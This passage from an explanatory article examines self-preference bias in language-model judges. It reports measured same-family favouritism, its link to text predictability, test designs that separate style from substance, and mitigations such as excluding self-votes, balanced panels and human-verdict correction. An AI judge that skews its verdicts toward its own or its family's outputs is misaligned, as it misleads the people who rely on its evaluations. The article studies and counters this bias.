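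Self-preference therefore seems to depend on the judge and the task. Ansari and colleagues found the largest effect, a lead of 1.22 places. With seven competitors in a list, that means winning about 17 percentage points more of the comparisons. They used other models rather than people as the baseline and made the judges rank answers without ties, so their method may explain part of the gap with the other studies.

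### Judges from the same family

A model barred from judging its own answers can still judge those of other models in its family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). A judge from each family compared answers from all four families, except those it had written itself.

Differences in answer quality can distort the obvious measure of a judge's bias, which is how much more it supports its own family's answers than those of other families. By that measure, the Qwen judge had a bias of 16 points and the Yi judge had none. But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so a fair judge would also have supported Qwen's more.

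The researchers instead compared how often each model family's answers won with that family's own judge and with the other judges, counting ties as half a win. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of comparisons with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the others. Yi's answers won 49.7% with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others. Both judges therefore favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points. Gemma had the largest preference for its own family, at 8.4 points, and Llama the smallest, at 3.4.

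The average preference was 6.7 points, larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a version of AlpacaEval's top ten. Adding the verdicts of two human raters to the analysis didn't reduce the effect. But the two raters agreed only moderately (κ = 0.48), so they may have missed some real differences in quality.

Much of a judge's preference for its own family's writing was associated with how predictable the text was to that judge. On average, a judge gave each successive token (a word or part of a word) a probability of about 0.50 in text from its own family and 0.25 in text from other families. When the researchers adjusted for this difference, the estimated family effect fell by 61%. They don't claim that predictability caused the preference. Models trained on similar data may find the same text predictable and also rate answers similarly.

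A similar link can form between models from different developers when one is trained on text the other wrote. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that a judge's later training data and the style of the answers both affected its self-preference.

### When no answer key can expose the bias

An answer key can show that a judge rewards familiar writing, because the judge will accept wrong answers written in that style. Giving the judge the key can also prevent this bias. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) gave judges the correct answer along with a model's answer and found little self-preference.

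A normative prompt, such as one asking what someone should do, has no answer key to check a ranking against. A judge that favours wording similar to its own can produce the same ranking as one that ranks answers by how persuasive their arguments are.

Self-preference is strongest on the criteria that leave the most room for taste. In the *PRIMEAPE* data, it averaged 5.7 points for overall quality and 5.3 for naturalness, but 1.7 for safety. People declared a tie on 94.6% of the safety comparisons, so the low figure may partly reflect how rarely the answers differed. Mikhailov and colleagues also cite Pombal and colleagues, who found stronger self-preference when judges assessed tone than when they checked whether an answer had followed instructions.

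A researcher could separate the effect of style from that of moral content by writing each position in each style. Suppose one answer advises a man to lend money to his brother and another advises him to refuse. The table shows which answers two hypothetical judges would choose, one that always supports lending and one that always prefers its own style.

| Comparison | Judge that supports lending | Judge that prefers its own style |
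|---|---|---|
| "Lend" in the judge's style, "refuse" in another style | lend | lend |
| "Lend" in another style, "refuse" in the judge's style | lend | refuse |

Only the second comparison distinguishes the two judges. An ordinary evaluation may contain only the first, because each model argues for its own position in its own style. For the second, people would have to check that the rewritten answers still made the same argument equally well.

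Such a test would not catch every form of self-preference. A model whose outputs put family loyalty first may express that view in its answers and then favor the same view as a judge. It would be responding to substance, but the same moral view would influence both the answers and the verdict.

In the public constitution study, GPT-5.2 judged only Llama models, but some may have been closer to its style than others. Soft Panel's two-point lead over Full is smaller than any of the four family preferences that Awuni and colleagues measured, so even a modest difference in familiarity could affect the comparison.

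### What reduces the bias

Hiding the models' names does little. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges who had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, by about 8%.

Written criteria did little to reduce self-preference either. It was 1.22 places when the judges had five criteria and 1.26, on a sample of 100 questions, when they had none. The two sets of rankings agreed on 91.5% of pairs, so the criteria mainly changed the order of close answers.

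Leaving out each model's vote on its own answers is easy and can change the ranking. With all eight judges included, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked fourth and Claude Sonnet 5 fifth. Judging by the published figures, they would swap places without each model's own vote. Since judges also favour other models from their own family, it would be safer to leave out each judge's votes on any model in its family.

A panel with one judge from each family reduces the bias. With the four families that Awuni and colleagues tested, each family's answers would keep only a quarter of the boost from their own judge, or about 0.9 to 2.1 points. The researchers found that panels with a different mix of judges disagreed with a balanced panel on 18.5% of comparisons, though ordinary disagreement between judges probably accounts for some of that.

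Judges on a balanced panel can still share mistakes, as Kohli's nine did. In the *PRIMEAPE* tests, the majority vote of the five best judges scored 48.9 on a 0-to-100 measure of agreement with people, while Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 49.4. When one of the five was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time.

Human verdicts on a sample of questions can reveal preferences that judges share as well as those of a single judge. A researcher can measure how much more often the judge prefers a model than people do, then subtract that difference from the win rate the judge gives the model on the full set. If the judge and a person disagree on 30% of comparisons, which is typical for closely matched models, the researcher can estimate the difference to within about five percentage points from 400 human verdicts.

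That is enough to detect a large bias, such as Sol's, but not to confirm a narrow result. Measuring the difference between the judge and people to within two points would take about 2,900 human verdicts, while measuring people's own preference directly would take about 2,400. Subtracting the difference from the judge's result is more precise than using the human verdicts alone only when the judge and people disagree on fewer than a quarter of comparisons.
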